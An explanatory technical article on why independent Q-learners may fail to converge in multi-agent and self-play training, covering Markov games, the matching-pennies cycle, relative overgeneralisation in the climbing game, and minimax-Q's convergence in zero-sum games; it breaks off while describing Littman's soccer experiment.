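# Non-convergence of independent learners in multi-agent and self-play training

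## Markov games, equilibrium and independent learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The classic convergence proofs apply to one agent in an environment whose rules do not change. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together in the same environment, such as robots sharing a warehouse, traders in a market, or a game-playing program practising against copies of itself. The simplest way to train them is to give each one a single-agent algorithm and let it treat the others as part of the environment. This often works, but convergence is not guaranteed in general, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn, and their behaviour can keep shifting for as long as training lasts.

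Most of the difficulty already appears in matching pennies, a children's game. Two players simultaneously show heads or tails. The row player wins a point from the column player if the coins match and loses a point to the column player if they differ. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
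| Row shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

### One learner in a fixed environment

If the column player is a machine that shows heads with probability 0.7 in every round, the row player faces a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving to each next state $s'$, a reward with mean $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which weights a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Repeated matching pennies against the machine has a single state. Playing heads gives an average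 reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per round, and playing tails gives −0.4.

The Q-value of a state-action pair is the expected discounted reward from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. For the optimal policy the Q-values satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state. With $\gamma=0.9$, showing heads forever against the machine is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4, and showing tails once before returning to heads is worth −0.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.2. The equation for $Q^*$ has exactly one solution, because applying its right-hand side to any two tables of Q-values multiplies the largest gap between them by at most $\gamma$. Repeated application therefore makes every starting table converge to $Q^*$.

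Q-learning finds this table without knowing $P$ or $R$. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and landing in $s'$, the agent changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the new observation moves the old estimate. Starting from zeros with $\alpha=0.1$, a win on heads lifts that entry to 0.1, and a loss on heads in the next round takes it to 0.09 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.09) = −0.001. Single updates are mostly noise. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the noise averages out and that the whole table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1, on these conditions:

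- The environment is a finite MDP with bounded rewards and $\gamma<1$. Its transition probabilities and mean rewards depend only on the state and action, and they stay the same throughout learning.
- The agent stores its Q-values in a look-up table, with a separate entry for each state-action pair.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The step sizes lie between 0 and 1 and, over the visits to each pair, satisfy $\sum\alpha=\infty$ and $\sum\alpha^2<\infty$.

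Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, an estimate can move any distance from a bad starting value. If the agent halves its step size at every visit, the steps add up to a finite total and the entry may stop short of its true value. Because the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the sampling noise averages out, which never happens with a constant step size of 0.1. A step size of $1/(k+1)$ on the $k$-th visit meets both conditions. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, point out that the infinite sum requires infinitely many visits, since no finite number of steps of size at most 1 can add up to infinity. Convergence does not otherwise depend on how the agent explores.

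Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning converges uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one step of experience (state, action, reward, next state), and the cards are stacked in order, with the newest on top. To take an action in some state, the player goes down the deck to a card that records that state and action, and accepts it with probability equal to its step size. If the card is rejected, the player discards it and looks for the next match. Once a card is accepted, the player receives its reward and continues from its next state, using only the cards below. The Q-table after $n$ updates holds exactly the optimal Q-values of this game played from the $n$th card down. As the deck grows, the game's average rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real environment, so its optimal Q-values do too. The proof assumes that all the cards come from one fixed environment,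 which is not the case when an opponent is also learning.

### Several agents in one environment

Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the model for several agents long before Q-learning existed. Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) proposed replacing the MDP with this model because MDP theory does not allow for a second adaptive agent. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call the model a Markov game.

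A Markov game keeps the states and discount factor of an MDP but gives each agent $i$ its own action set and reward function $R_i$. All agents observe the state and act simultaneously, and the next state and each agent's reward depend on the full joint action $\mathbf a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$. A Markov game with one agent is an MDP, and one with a single state is a repeated matrix game, as in matching pennies.

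Q-values now attach to joint actions, and each agent has its own. At a single state they form a payoff matrix, the stage game, with entries

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf a)=\mathbb E\left[R_i(s,\mathbf a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\right],$$

where $V_i(s')$ is what agent $i$ expects to earn from the next state on. The stage game changes whenever the estimates of $V_i$ change. In the single-agent update the agent takes the maximum over a list of numbers. Here it holds a matrix in which it controls only one coordinate, and what should replace the maximum is a choice on which later algorithms, beginning with Littman's minimax-Q, differ.

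Much depends on how the agents' rewards are related. In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) gives a two-action example that pays both agents 10 if they pick corresponding actions and 0 otherwise. In a two-agent zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, one agent's gain is the other's loss. A general-sum game places no restriction on the rewards. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives each agent 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

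A best response is a policy that earns the most against a fixed set of other agents' policies. If every other agent keeps a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP, so Q-learning will find a best response under the conditions listed above. If the column player shows heads with probability $q$, the row player earns $2q-1$ from heads and $1-2q$ from tails. The row player's best response is to always show heads when $q$ is above ½ and always show tails when $q$ is below ½. When $q$ is exactly ½, every policy does equally well. The column player's best response is to always show the side that the row player shows less often, and any policy is a best response if the row player shows both equally often.

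A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, each of which is a best response to the rest. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability one half, which gives each an average payoff of zero. No pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium, because one player can always gain by turning its coin over. A method that can only output deterministic policies, such as greedy Q-learning, therefore cannot represent the solution.

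Shapley proved that two-agent zero-sum games of the kind he studied have an equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend on the state but not on the time step. Fink and Takahashi extended this result to general-sum games in 1964, as Garrido-Merchán recounts. These results do not guarantee that the equilibrium is unique or good for the agents. The coordination game of Claus and Boutilier has two equally good deterministic equilibria, and agents that aim at different ones receive no reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each agent a reward of 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

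Every two-agent zero-sum game also has a value, the average payoff that each side can guarantee itself by playing well. A policy's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains against it beyond that value. The value of matching pennies is zero, so a player that shows heads with probability $p$ has exploitability $|2p-1|$, which is 0 for a fair coin and 1 for a player that always shows heads. The score between two particular policies is a different quantity and can be misleading. Garrido-Merchán gives a two-state zero-sum game where one pair of fixed policies yields the row agent 6.711 from the first state, although the value there is 4.737. The surplus of 1.974 comes from the column agent's mistakes and does not measure how well the row agent would do against a competent opponent.

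### Independent learners, joint-action learners and self-play

An independent learner runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards. Claus and Boutilier introduced the term together with its counterpart, the joint-action learner, which observes the other agents' actions and learns a Q-value for every joint action. It estimates each opponent's policy from counts of that opponent's past actions, and scores its own actions by averaging the Q-values over those estimates.

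In matching pennies, an independent learner keeps two numbers, one for heads and one for tails. A joint-action learner keeps four, one for each pair of actions, plus a tally of the opponent's past plays. Against the 70% machine, both rank heads above tails. If the machine starts playing heads at a different rate, the joint-action learner only has to update its tally, because its four payoffs are still correct. The independent learner has to relearn both of its numbers, because they combine the payoffs with the opponent's frequencies. Claus and Boutilier found that the extra information helped only somewhat in the coordination game, averaged over 100 trials. Their joint-action learners used the tally to average their payoffs into one score per action before choosing, and these scores were much the same as the two that an independent learner keeps.

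Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used independent Q-learners as a benchmark in a simulation of hunters chasing prey on a grid. Hunters that exchanged policies or records of successful chases learned faster than independent ones but ended up performing no better. But in a joint task, where two hunters had to close in on the same prey, hunters that could sense their partners learned slowly at first and eventually outperformed independent hunters. Tan also noted that keeping track of other agents can make the state space grow exponentially with their number.

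In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, or against other agents training alongside it. The agent can do this whatever information it learns from, so an independent learner can train by self-play. Littman trained two Q-learners this way in a small soccer game. They shared a design but kept separate tables, and neither recorded anything about its opponent's actions.

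### What it means to converge

Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) write in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that independent learners may fail to converge outside special cases, though they sometimes perform well in practice. "Converge" has at least three meanings in such statements.

Last-iterate convergence means that the agents' current policies approach a limit. Average convergence means that the running average of their play approaches a limit, even if the current policies do not. Convergence can also mean that exploitability falls to zero, so that in the limit no opponent could gain by adapting. General-sum games have no single value to measure exploitability against. The usual substitute is the most that any one agent could gain by deviating alone, which is 2 for a cooperating pair in the prisoner's dilemma.

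Matching pennies shows how these meanings differ. Suppose the players start at heads-heads and take turns switching to a best response. The column player is losing, so it moves to tails. Now the row player is losing, so it moves to tails as well. The column player then goes back to heads and the row player follows, which returns them to heads-heads.

| Round | Row | Column | Row's payoff | Player that switches next |
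|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 1 | column |
| 2 | heads | tails | −1 | row |
| 3 | tails | tails | 1 | column |
| 4 | tails | heads | −1 | row |

The cycle repeats forever, so the current policies never settle. Each policy is deterministic and has exploitability 1, the maximum in this game. Yet over any four consecutive rounds, each player shows heads exactly twice and earns zero in total, which matches the equilibrium frequencies and the value of the game. The row player's counts of heads and tails never differ by more than 2, so after $t$ rounds, a policy that randomizes with the row player's average frequencies has exploitability of at most $2/t$. From round 1,000 on, this is at most 0.002. One could therefore correctly report the exploitability of this run as 1 or as nearly 0, depending on whether one evaluates the current policy or the average.

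This hand-built process is simpler than any real training run, but Garrido-Merchán expects greedy Q-learners to cycle through the same four cells and warns that a flat learning curve in such a game points to a cycle rather than convergence. The good average also doesn't help an engineer who deploys only the final policy, because any attentive opponent can beat that policy every time. The engineer would have to keep the earlier policies and choose among them at random to benefit from the average.

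Even when each player's average play matches the equilibrium frequencies, their average payoffs may not match the equilibrium payoffs, because the players' moves may be correlated. If the players had alternated between heads-heads and tails-tails, each would still have shown heads half the time, but the column player would have lost every round.

Settled policies do not guarantee a good outcome either. Littman reports that pairs of Q-learners are prone to "locking up" at a point where both stop learning too early. Conversely, exploitability can be zero while policies keep changing. In a game where every payoff is zero, no policy can be exploited, and the agents have no incentive to keep any particular policy.

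Researchers dispute whether equilibrium is the right goal. Zhang and colleagues report the objection that equilibrium assumes agents can reason about one another without limit, and that it might be better to look for the best learning strategy against a specified class of opponents. They also describe another measure, regret, which is how far an agent's total reward falls short of what the best single fixed choice would have earned in hindsight. Learning is no-regret when the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. The cycling players above meet this condition, since over a full cycle neither would have earned more by leaving its coin on one side.

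## How one agent's learning breaks another agent's convergence proof

Q-learning finds a best response when every other agent keeps a fixed policy. The rewards and transitions it learns from are then those of the Markov game, averaged over what the other agents do. Write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)$ for the probability that they choose those actions in state $s$. Agent $i$ faces the decision process

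$$R_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\,R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),\qquad P_i^{\pi}(s'|s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\,P(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The induced process is the MDP that one player faces given the other player's current strategy. In matching pennies, suppose the column player goes from showing heads 70% of the time to showing it 40% of the time. The row player's average reward for heads drops from 0.4 to −0.2, and its reward for tails rises from −0.4 to 0.2. The rules of the game haven't changed, but the row player now faces a different MDP, with the opposite best action. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) therefore gives the induced process a time index, so that each player faces a separate MDP in each episode.

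An agent's own learning does not break the proof in this way. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) analyzes a single agent that keeps changing how it picks actions. The equation for $Q^*$ has the same unique solution throughout, because the rewards and transition probabilities do not depend on the agent's policy.

A joint-action learner stores a separate Q-value for each combination of the agents' actions, but it still has to predict what the other agents will do, both now and in later states. Its table also gets large. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) count 42 Q-values per state for independent learners when there are seven agents with six actions each. A table over joint actions needs $6^7$, or 279,936.

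### The moving fixed point

The right-hand side of the equation for $Q^*$ is a rule that turns one Q-table into another, called the Bellman operator. For the induced process it is

$$(T_\pi Q)(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\Big[R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i})\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Whatever the other agents' policies are at a given moment, $T_\pi$ still multiplies the largest gap between two tables by at most $\gamma$ and has exactly one fixed point, $Q^*_\pi$. But the convergence proof also assumes that successive updates pull the table towards the same fixed point, and this assumption fails because each change in $\pi_{-i}$ moves the fixed point.

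To bound how far the optimal Q-values can move, let all rewards lie in $[0,1]$, so that these values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose the other agents switch from $\pi_{-i}$ to $\pi'_{-i}$, and in every state the distribution of their joint action shifts by at most $d$ in total variation, so no set of joint actions gains or loses more than $d$ in probability.

Put $Q^*_\pi$ into both operators. The square bracket is then a number between 0 and $1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)=1/(1-\gamma)$, and the two operators average it with different weights. Moving at most $d$ of probability from some joint actions to others changes the average by at most $d$ times the width of that range, so

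$$\|T_{\pi'}Q^*_\pi-T_\pi Q^*_\pi\|\le\frac{d}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest absolute entry. Now let $D=\|Q^*_{\pi'}-Q^*_\pi\|$ be the distance between the two fixed points. Each table is unchanged by its own operator, and a detour through $T_{\pi'}Q^*_\pi$ gives

$$D\le\|T_{\pi'}Q^*_{\pi'}-T_{\pi'}Q^*_\pi\|+\|T_{\pi'}Q^*_\pi-T_\pi Q^*_\pi\|\le\gamma D+\frac{d}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\le\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

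With $\gamma=0.9$ and $d=0.01$, the bound is 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, so a 1% change in behaviour can move the correct answer by up to a tenth of its range. The 1% is the combined change across all the other agents. If ten of them randomize independently and each shifts by 0.1%, their joint distribution can shift by as much as 1%.

A small example comes close to the bound. Two robots carry a crate, and the first receives a reward of 1 for each step its partner holds on. If the partner lets go, the crate breaks and the first robot receives nothing from that step on. With a partner that never lets go, the first robot's value is 10. If the partner lets go with probability 0.01 per step, the value satisfies $V=0.99(1+0.9V)$, which gives 9.08, a fall of 0.92. The loss is this large because letting go changes the robot's next state as well as its reward for that step. In a game with a single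 state, only the reward can change, and the same argument gives the smaller bound $d/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.1 here.

Bounds of this kind predate their use in games. *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) proves that optimal values in a discounted MDP change by at most a constant times the change in costs or transition probabilities. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a paper on web agents in changing environments, contains a one-step version in which two models' Bellman updates differ by at most the change in rewards plus the change in transitions times the size of the value function. For tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) bounds the change in optimal value and gives an example that matches the bound up to a constant factor.

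### Whether the table can keep up

A moving target need not be fatal if the learner can follow it. To see what following takes, ignore sampling noise and let the agent update every entry of its table at once with step size $\alpha$. Let $E_t$ be the largest error relative to the current fixed point, and $D_t$ the distance the fixed point moves after the update. Then

$$E_{t+1}\le\big(1-\alpha(1-\gamma)\big)E_t+D_t.$$

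In a fixed environment $D_t=0$, and the error shrinks to zero because the step sizes have an infinite sum. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, each update removes 1% of the error. If the other agents shift by $d$ between updates, the error bound levels off at $d/(\alpha(1-\gamma)^3)$. This bound guarantees an error of at most 1 only if they shift by no more than 0.0001 per update. The error is smaller in many games, but a convergence proof has to cover the worst case.

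The single-agent proof needs the step size to shrink so that noise averages out, but a smaller step size also makes the learner slower to adapt to the other agents' changes. At $\alpha=0.001$, each update removes only 0.1% of the error. The delay would matter less if the other agents' learning slowed down even faster, and some later methods do make agents learn at very unequal speeds. But small steps can still cause large changes in behaviour. A greedy agent whose Q-values for heads and tails are 0.001 and 0 shows heads every time. If an update lowers the value for heads by 0.002, the agent shows tails every time, a shift of $d=1$.

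If the other agents' policies converge, the fixed point stops moving and agent $i$'s Q-learning can converge to it. But the proofs that those policies converge require agent $i$'s policy to converge first, so each proof assumes the other's conclusion.

Szita, Takács and Lörincz (2002) show in *ε-MDPs* that Q-learning still finds near-optimal policies in a changing environment if the transition probabilities stay within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a fixed set, with an eventual error proportional to $\varepsilon$. Csáji and Monostori extend this to changing costs. An agent could use these results if it knew that its partners' behaviour would stay within a small range, but two learners in matching pennies can swing between always heads and always tails, which are as far apart as two policies can be.

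Watkins and Dayan's proof represents an agent's experience as a deck of cards. When other agents are also learning, old cards record play against policies those agents no longer use, so the deck's averages describe a mixture of past opponents. Garrido-Merchán writes that the learned values belong to no fixed game. The stored experience that deep Q-learning reuses goes out of date for the same reason.

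### Opponents with memory

So far, the other agents' policies have depended only on the current state, and the problem has been that these policies change. A second problem is that another agent's next action usually depends on past play, so the current state and action no longer determine the probabilities of what follows. Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat made this point in the title of a 2011 paper, *The World of Independent Learners Is Not Markovian*.

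An opponent with memory can break the Markov property even if it isn't learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat is a fixed rule that cooperates first and then copies the learner's previous move. Defecting against it earns 5 if the learner cooperated last round and 1 if the learner defected, so a learner that sees only the game's single state can't assign defection one mean reward. Garrido-Merchán restores the Markov property by adding the opponent's next move to the state. With $\gamma=0.6$, the optimal policy in the resulting two-state MDP alternates between defecting and cooperating, which a learner can't do if it can't distinguish the two states. This policy has a discounted return of 7.81 from the start, compared with 7.5 for always cooperating and 6.5 for always defecting.

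A Q-learning opponent's whole Q-table acts as memory. Suppose the column player in matching pennies is a greedy Q-learner with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0$, and its table holds 0.05 for heads and 0.04 for tails, so it shows heads. If the row player also shows heads, the column player loses and its entry for heads falls to −0.055, so it shows tails next. If the row player shows tails, the column player wins, the entry rises to 0.145, and it shows heads again. The row player's reward for showing heads in the next round is therefore −1 if it showed heads in this round and 1 if it showed tails, even though the state is the same in both cases.

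If the row player could see the column player's table, it could treat the table as part of the state, and the process would be Markov again. An independent learner can't see the table, so its problem is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only part of what determines the future. The Q-learning theorem does not cover that case.

### The matching-pennies cycle as a sequence of MDPs

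The best-response cycle in matching pennies has four rounds, with the players taking turns to switch. The table below shows the cycle with the optimal Q-values of each player's induced process for $\gamma=0.9$. If the opponent always plays the same side, the winning choice is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$. Making the losing choice once and then switching is worth $-1+0.9\times10=8$.

| Round | Row shows | Column shows | Row's $Q^*$ (heads, tails) | Column's $Q^*$ (heads, tails) |
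|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 10, 8 | 8, 10 |
| 2 | heads | tails | 8, 10 | 8, 10 |
| 3 | tails | tails | 8, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 4 | tails | heads | 10, 8 | 10, 8 |

Each switch improves the switching player's position but reverses the order of the opponent's two values, so the opponent's policy is no longer correct.

The fixed point moves by only 2 at each reversal, far less than the bound would allow for such a large change in behaviour, but this is enough to reverse the best action. In the crate example, the values moved by 0.92 and the robot's best action stayed the same. The distance a fixed point moves limits the error in the Q-values, but the effect on the policy depends on how close the values of the best actions were before the move.

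Over the four-round cycle, each side of the coin wins once and loses once for the row player, so averaging gives both an immediate reward of zero. Zero is the correct value against a column player that tosses a fair coin, but it is wrong against the policy the column player actually uses in each of the four rounds. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) describes the same kind of chase in rock-paper-scissors, where one agent comes to favour paper, the other learns to play scissors, and the first adapts in turn.

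### The climbing game, where learners settle on the wrong answer

Agents with a shared reward have no reason to chase each other, and they can still do badly. Claus and Boutilier's climbing game pays both agents the amount in the cell:

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

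The best joint action is (a, a), with a reward of 11. But early in training the partner tries all three actions about equally often. Matignon and colleagues calculate that, against such a partner, the agent's average rewards are −6.33 for a, −5.67 for b and 1.67 for c, so a looks worst. For the partner, which chooses columns, the averages are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so a looks second worst. Both agents therefore learn to prefer c.

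These estimates are accurate, and c is the best response to a partner who plays at random. Later play can be calculated by assuming that each agent knows the current average payoff of each of its actions and explores by playing a uniformly random action with probability $\varepsilon$. With the partner settled on c, b is worth $6-11.67\varepsilon$ to the agent and c is worth $5-3.33\varepsilon$, so the agent moves to b once $\varepsilon$ falls below 0.12. By the same calculation, the partner follows once $\varepsilon$ falls below about 0.08, which brings them to (b, b), earning 7. Neither can gain by moving alone, and an agent that tries a while its partner is on b loses 30.

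If the partner had been committed to action a from the start, a would have been the agent's best response for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.58. But neither agent has a reason to commit first. Garrido-Merchán calls this effect relative overgeneralisation. Averaging over a partner's uncertain behaviour penalizes an action that is excellent with the right partner action and terrible with the others.

The climbing game is often discussed together with nonstationarity, but the agents here converge, and to a Nash equilibrium. Matignon and colleagues separate five problems that can keep independent learners with a shared reward from coordinating:

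- **Nonstationarity.** The rewards and transitions an agent faces change because its partners' policies change.
- **Pareto-selection.** Several joint actions are equally good, but combining one agent's part of one with another agent's part of another is worse. This can go wrong even if every agent knows its own optimal actions.
- **Stochasticity.** The game's own rewards are noisy, and an agent can't tell noise from a change in its partner. In one variant of the climbing game, (b, b) pays one of two rewards with equal probability, averaging 7.
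- **Alter-exploration.** A partner's exploratory move looks like a change of policy, and an agent that adapts to it may unsettle others. If $n$ agents each explore with probability $\varepsilon$, at least one explores with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For ten agents at 10% this is 65%.
- **Shadowed equilibria.** A joint action looks safer than an equilibrium because miscoordination around it costs less. In the climbing game, one agent leaving (a, a) or (b, b) alone can bring the reward down to −30, while the worst result of leaving (c, c) alone is 0.

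In their experiments, the success of plain independent Q-learning depended heavily on the game. They ran it 500 times per game, with exploration schedules tuned for the best results, and checked whether the agents' final greedy choices formed the best joint action. The choices did so in every trial of a game with only the Pareto-selection problem, in 97% of trials with an added penalty of 100 for mismatched choices, and in 16% of trials of the climbing game. Both agents were learning in all three games, so nonstationarity alone can't explain the difference. In the climbing game, they also tested a variant in which each agent raises its estimates after good results and ignores bad ones. Those agents found (a, a) in every trial, although each still had a partner that was learning.

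## Minimax-Q and the zero-sum case

The values an independent Q-learner is trying to learn change as the other agents learn, because they average over what those agents currently do. In a two-agent zero-sum game, an agent can instead learn the highest expected return it can guarantee from each state, whatever the opponent does. This return depends only on the rules of the game, so it stays the same while the opponent learns. Minimax-Q, which Littman introduced in 1994 along with the Markov game framework, is a version of Q-learning that estimates this guaranteed return.

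### The algorithm

The agent keeps a table $Q(s,a,o)$ with one entry for each combination of state, own action $a$ and opponent action $o$. An entry estimates the discounted reward from that pair of actions if both sides play optimally afterwards. The agent also stores a value $V(s)$ and a policy $\pi(s,\cdot)$ for each state. Littman set all the values to 1 at the start and made all the policies uniformly random. Each step of learning then goes as follows:

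1. The agent picks a random action with probability 0.2, and otherwise draws one from $\pi(s,\cdot)$.
2. It observes the opponent's action $o$, its own reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and changes one entry: $Q(s,a,o)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma V(s')\right]$.
3. It recomputes the policy and value of the state it has just left, using
$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{o}\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o).$$
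4. It reduces the step size $\alpha$ slightly.

In the third step, the agent scores each mixed policy by its expected value against the opponent action that hurts it most, then picks the policy with the highest score, called the maximin policy. The agent only needs to check the opponent's single actions, because randomizing over them gives an average of their results, which can't be lower than the smallest one.

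This calculation is a linear program, which means maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Suppose the stage game is matching pennies with a larger prize for matching on heads:

| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shows heads | 2 | −1 |
| Agent shows tails | −1 | 1 |

If the agent shows heads with probability $p$, it earns $3p-1$ on average against heads and $1-2p$ against tails. The linear program finds the largest $v$ for which both amounts are at least $v$, which is $v=0.2$ at $p=0.4$. The agent shows heads less than half the time, even though heads has the bigger prize, because showing it more often would let the opponent gain by showing tails.

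The value of the stage game, 0.2, replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update. If an action pair with a current estimate of 0.5 leads to this state with no immediate reward, then with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$ the new estimate is 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.468. Using the largest entry in the matrix, 2, would give 0.63, but that assumes the opponent will choose the action that is best for the agent.

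If the opponent has only one action, minimax-Q is ordinary Q-learning. In games with alternating moves, such as backgammon, the agent doesn't need a linear program, because the maximum or minimum over the mover's actions gives the value.

*An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Veloso, 2000) describes minimax-Q as the learning counterpart of a procedure from Shapley's 1953 paper. That procedure uses the known rules of the game to build the stage game at every state, solves each one, and repeats with the new values.

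### Why the convergence proof survives

The single-agent proof relies on an operator that shrinks the gap between any two Q-tables and has a fixed point that does not move during training. Minimax-Q keeps both properties because changing each entry of a payoff matrix by at most $c$ changes the value of the matrix game by at most $c$.

To see this, let $A$ and $B$ be two payoff matrices whose corresponding entries differ by at most $c$, and write $\operatorname{val}$ for the value of a matrix game. A maximin policy for $A$ earns at least $\operatorname{val}A$ in $A$ against every opponent action. The same policy's average payoff in $B$ against each action is lower by at most $c$, so $\operatorname{val}B\ge\operatorname{val}A-c$. Swapping the matrices gives $\operatorname{val}A\ge\operatorname{val}B-c$. In the example above, raising the top prize from 2 to 3 raises the value only from 0.2 to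 0.33, because the agent now shows heads a third of the time.

The operator behind minimax-Q is

$$(HQ)(s,a,o)=R(s,a,o)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a,o)\,\operatorname{val}Q(s'),$$

where $Q(s')$ is the matrix of Q-values at the next state. If two tables differ by at most $c$, the values of their stage games differ by at most $c$, and so do averages of those values. The factor $\gamma$ then brings the difference down to at most $\gamma c$. Repeated application of $H$ therefore leads from any starting table to a single fixed point.

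The opponent's policy doesn't appear in $H$, so a change in the opponent's behaviour doesn't change the correct Q-values for minimax-Q. For an independent learner, a shift of $d$ in the other agents' behaviour can move them by as much as $d/(1-\gamma)^2$. The opponent still influences which entries the minimax-Q agent updates and how often. An opponent with memory doesn't change the fixed point either, because each entry is indexed by the action the opponent actually took, regardless of how it chose that action.

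Littman's 1994 paper contained no convergence proof. In 2019, Littman recalled in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that he couldn't find one until he worked with Csaba Szepesvári. *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) proved convergence for a family of Q-learning methods. These methods can replace the maximum in the update with any summary of the next state's Q-values that never changes by more than the largest change in those values. The maximum, minimum, mean, median and matrix-game value all qualify, but a Boltzmann-weighted average, which weights actions by exponentials of their Q-values, does not.

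The proof compares the real algorithm with a hypothetical one that always uses the correct value of the next state. Each entry in the hypothetical table is an average of noisy samples with the right mean, so it converges by standard results on stochastic averaging. The real algorithm uses its current table, which is partly wrong, so an update with step size $\alpha$ keeps $1-\alpha$ times the entry's old error and adds at most $\gamma\alpha$ times the largest error in the table. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the errors shrink overall, even though the agent updates entries at different times and from outdated values.

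The conditions on step sizes are the same as for Q-learning, except that they apply to each combination of state and joint action, so each combination must occur infinitely often. Bowling and Veloso stress that the opponent's policy need not converge.

*Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025), a paper on tree search in games with simultaneous moves, uses the contraction to show that an exact $D$-step lookahead multiplies the error in the estimated values by at most $\gamma^D$. With $\gamma=0.9$, ten steps remove at least 65% of the error. *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) uses the contraction to analyze a rule in which players respond to beliefs formed from past play.

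Even in zero-sum games, some sensible algorithms don't converge. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2026) studies methods that are given the rules of the game and are designed to reach the solution faster than Shapley's procedure. One such method, from 1969, solves the stage games for both players' policies, computes the long-run value of that pair of policies, and repeats. It can cycle forever among bad policies. A 1991 modification was meant to fix this, but Badger and colleagues show that it can also cycle, contradicting its published proof.

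They also show that if one more round of Shapley's procedure would change no entry in an unfinished table of state values by more than $\delta$, neither player can gain more than $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating from the policies computed from that table. For $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is $18\delta$.

### The soccer experiment

Littman tested minimax-Q on a small soccer game. Two players occupy different squares of a 4 × 5 grid, and one of them has the ball. On each turn, each player chooses to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the game then carries out the two moves in random order. A player that tries to enter the other's square stays where it is, and the other player ends up with the ball. Carrying the ball into the goal earns one point and resets the board, with possession going to a random player.

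Littman trained four policies for one million steps each, with $\gamma=0.9$. Two came from minimax-Q and two from ordinary Q-learning, which ignored the opponent's actions. With each method, one learner trained against a random player and the other in self-play. He then froze each policy and tested it against a random player, a simple hand-built player, and a challenger, which was a new Q-learner trained to beat that policy.

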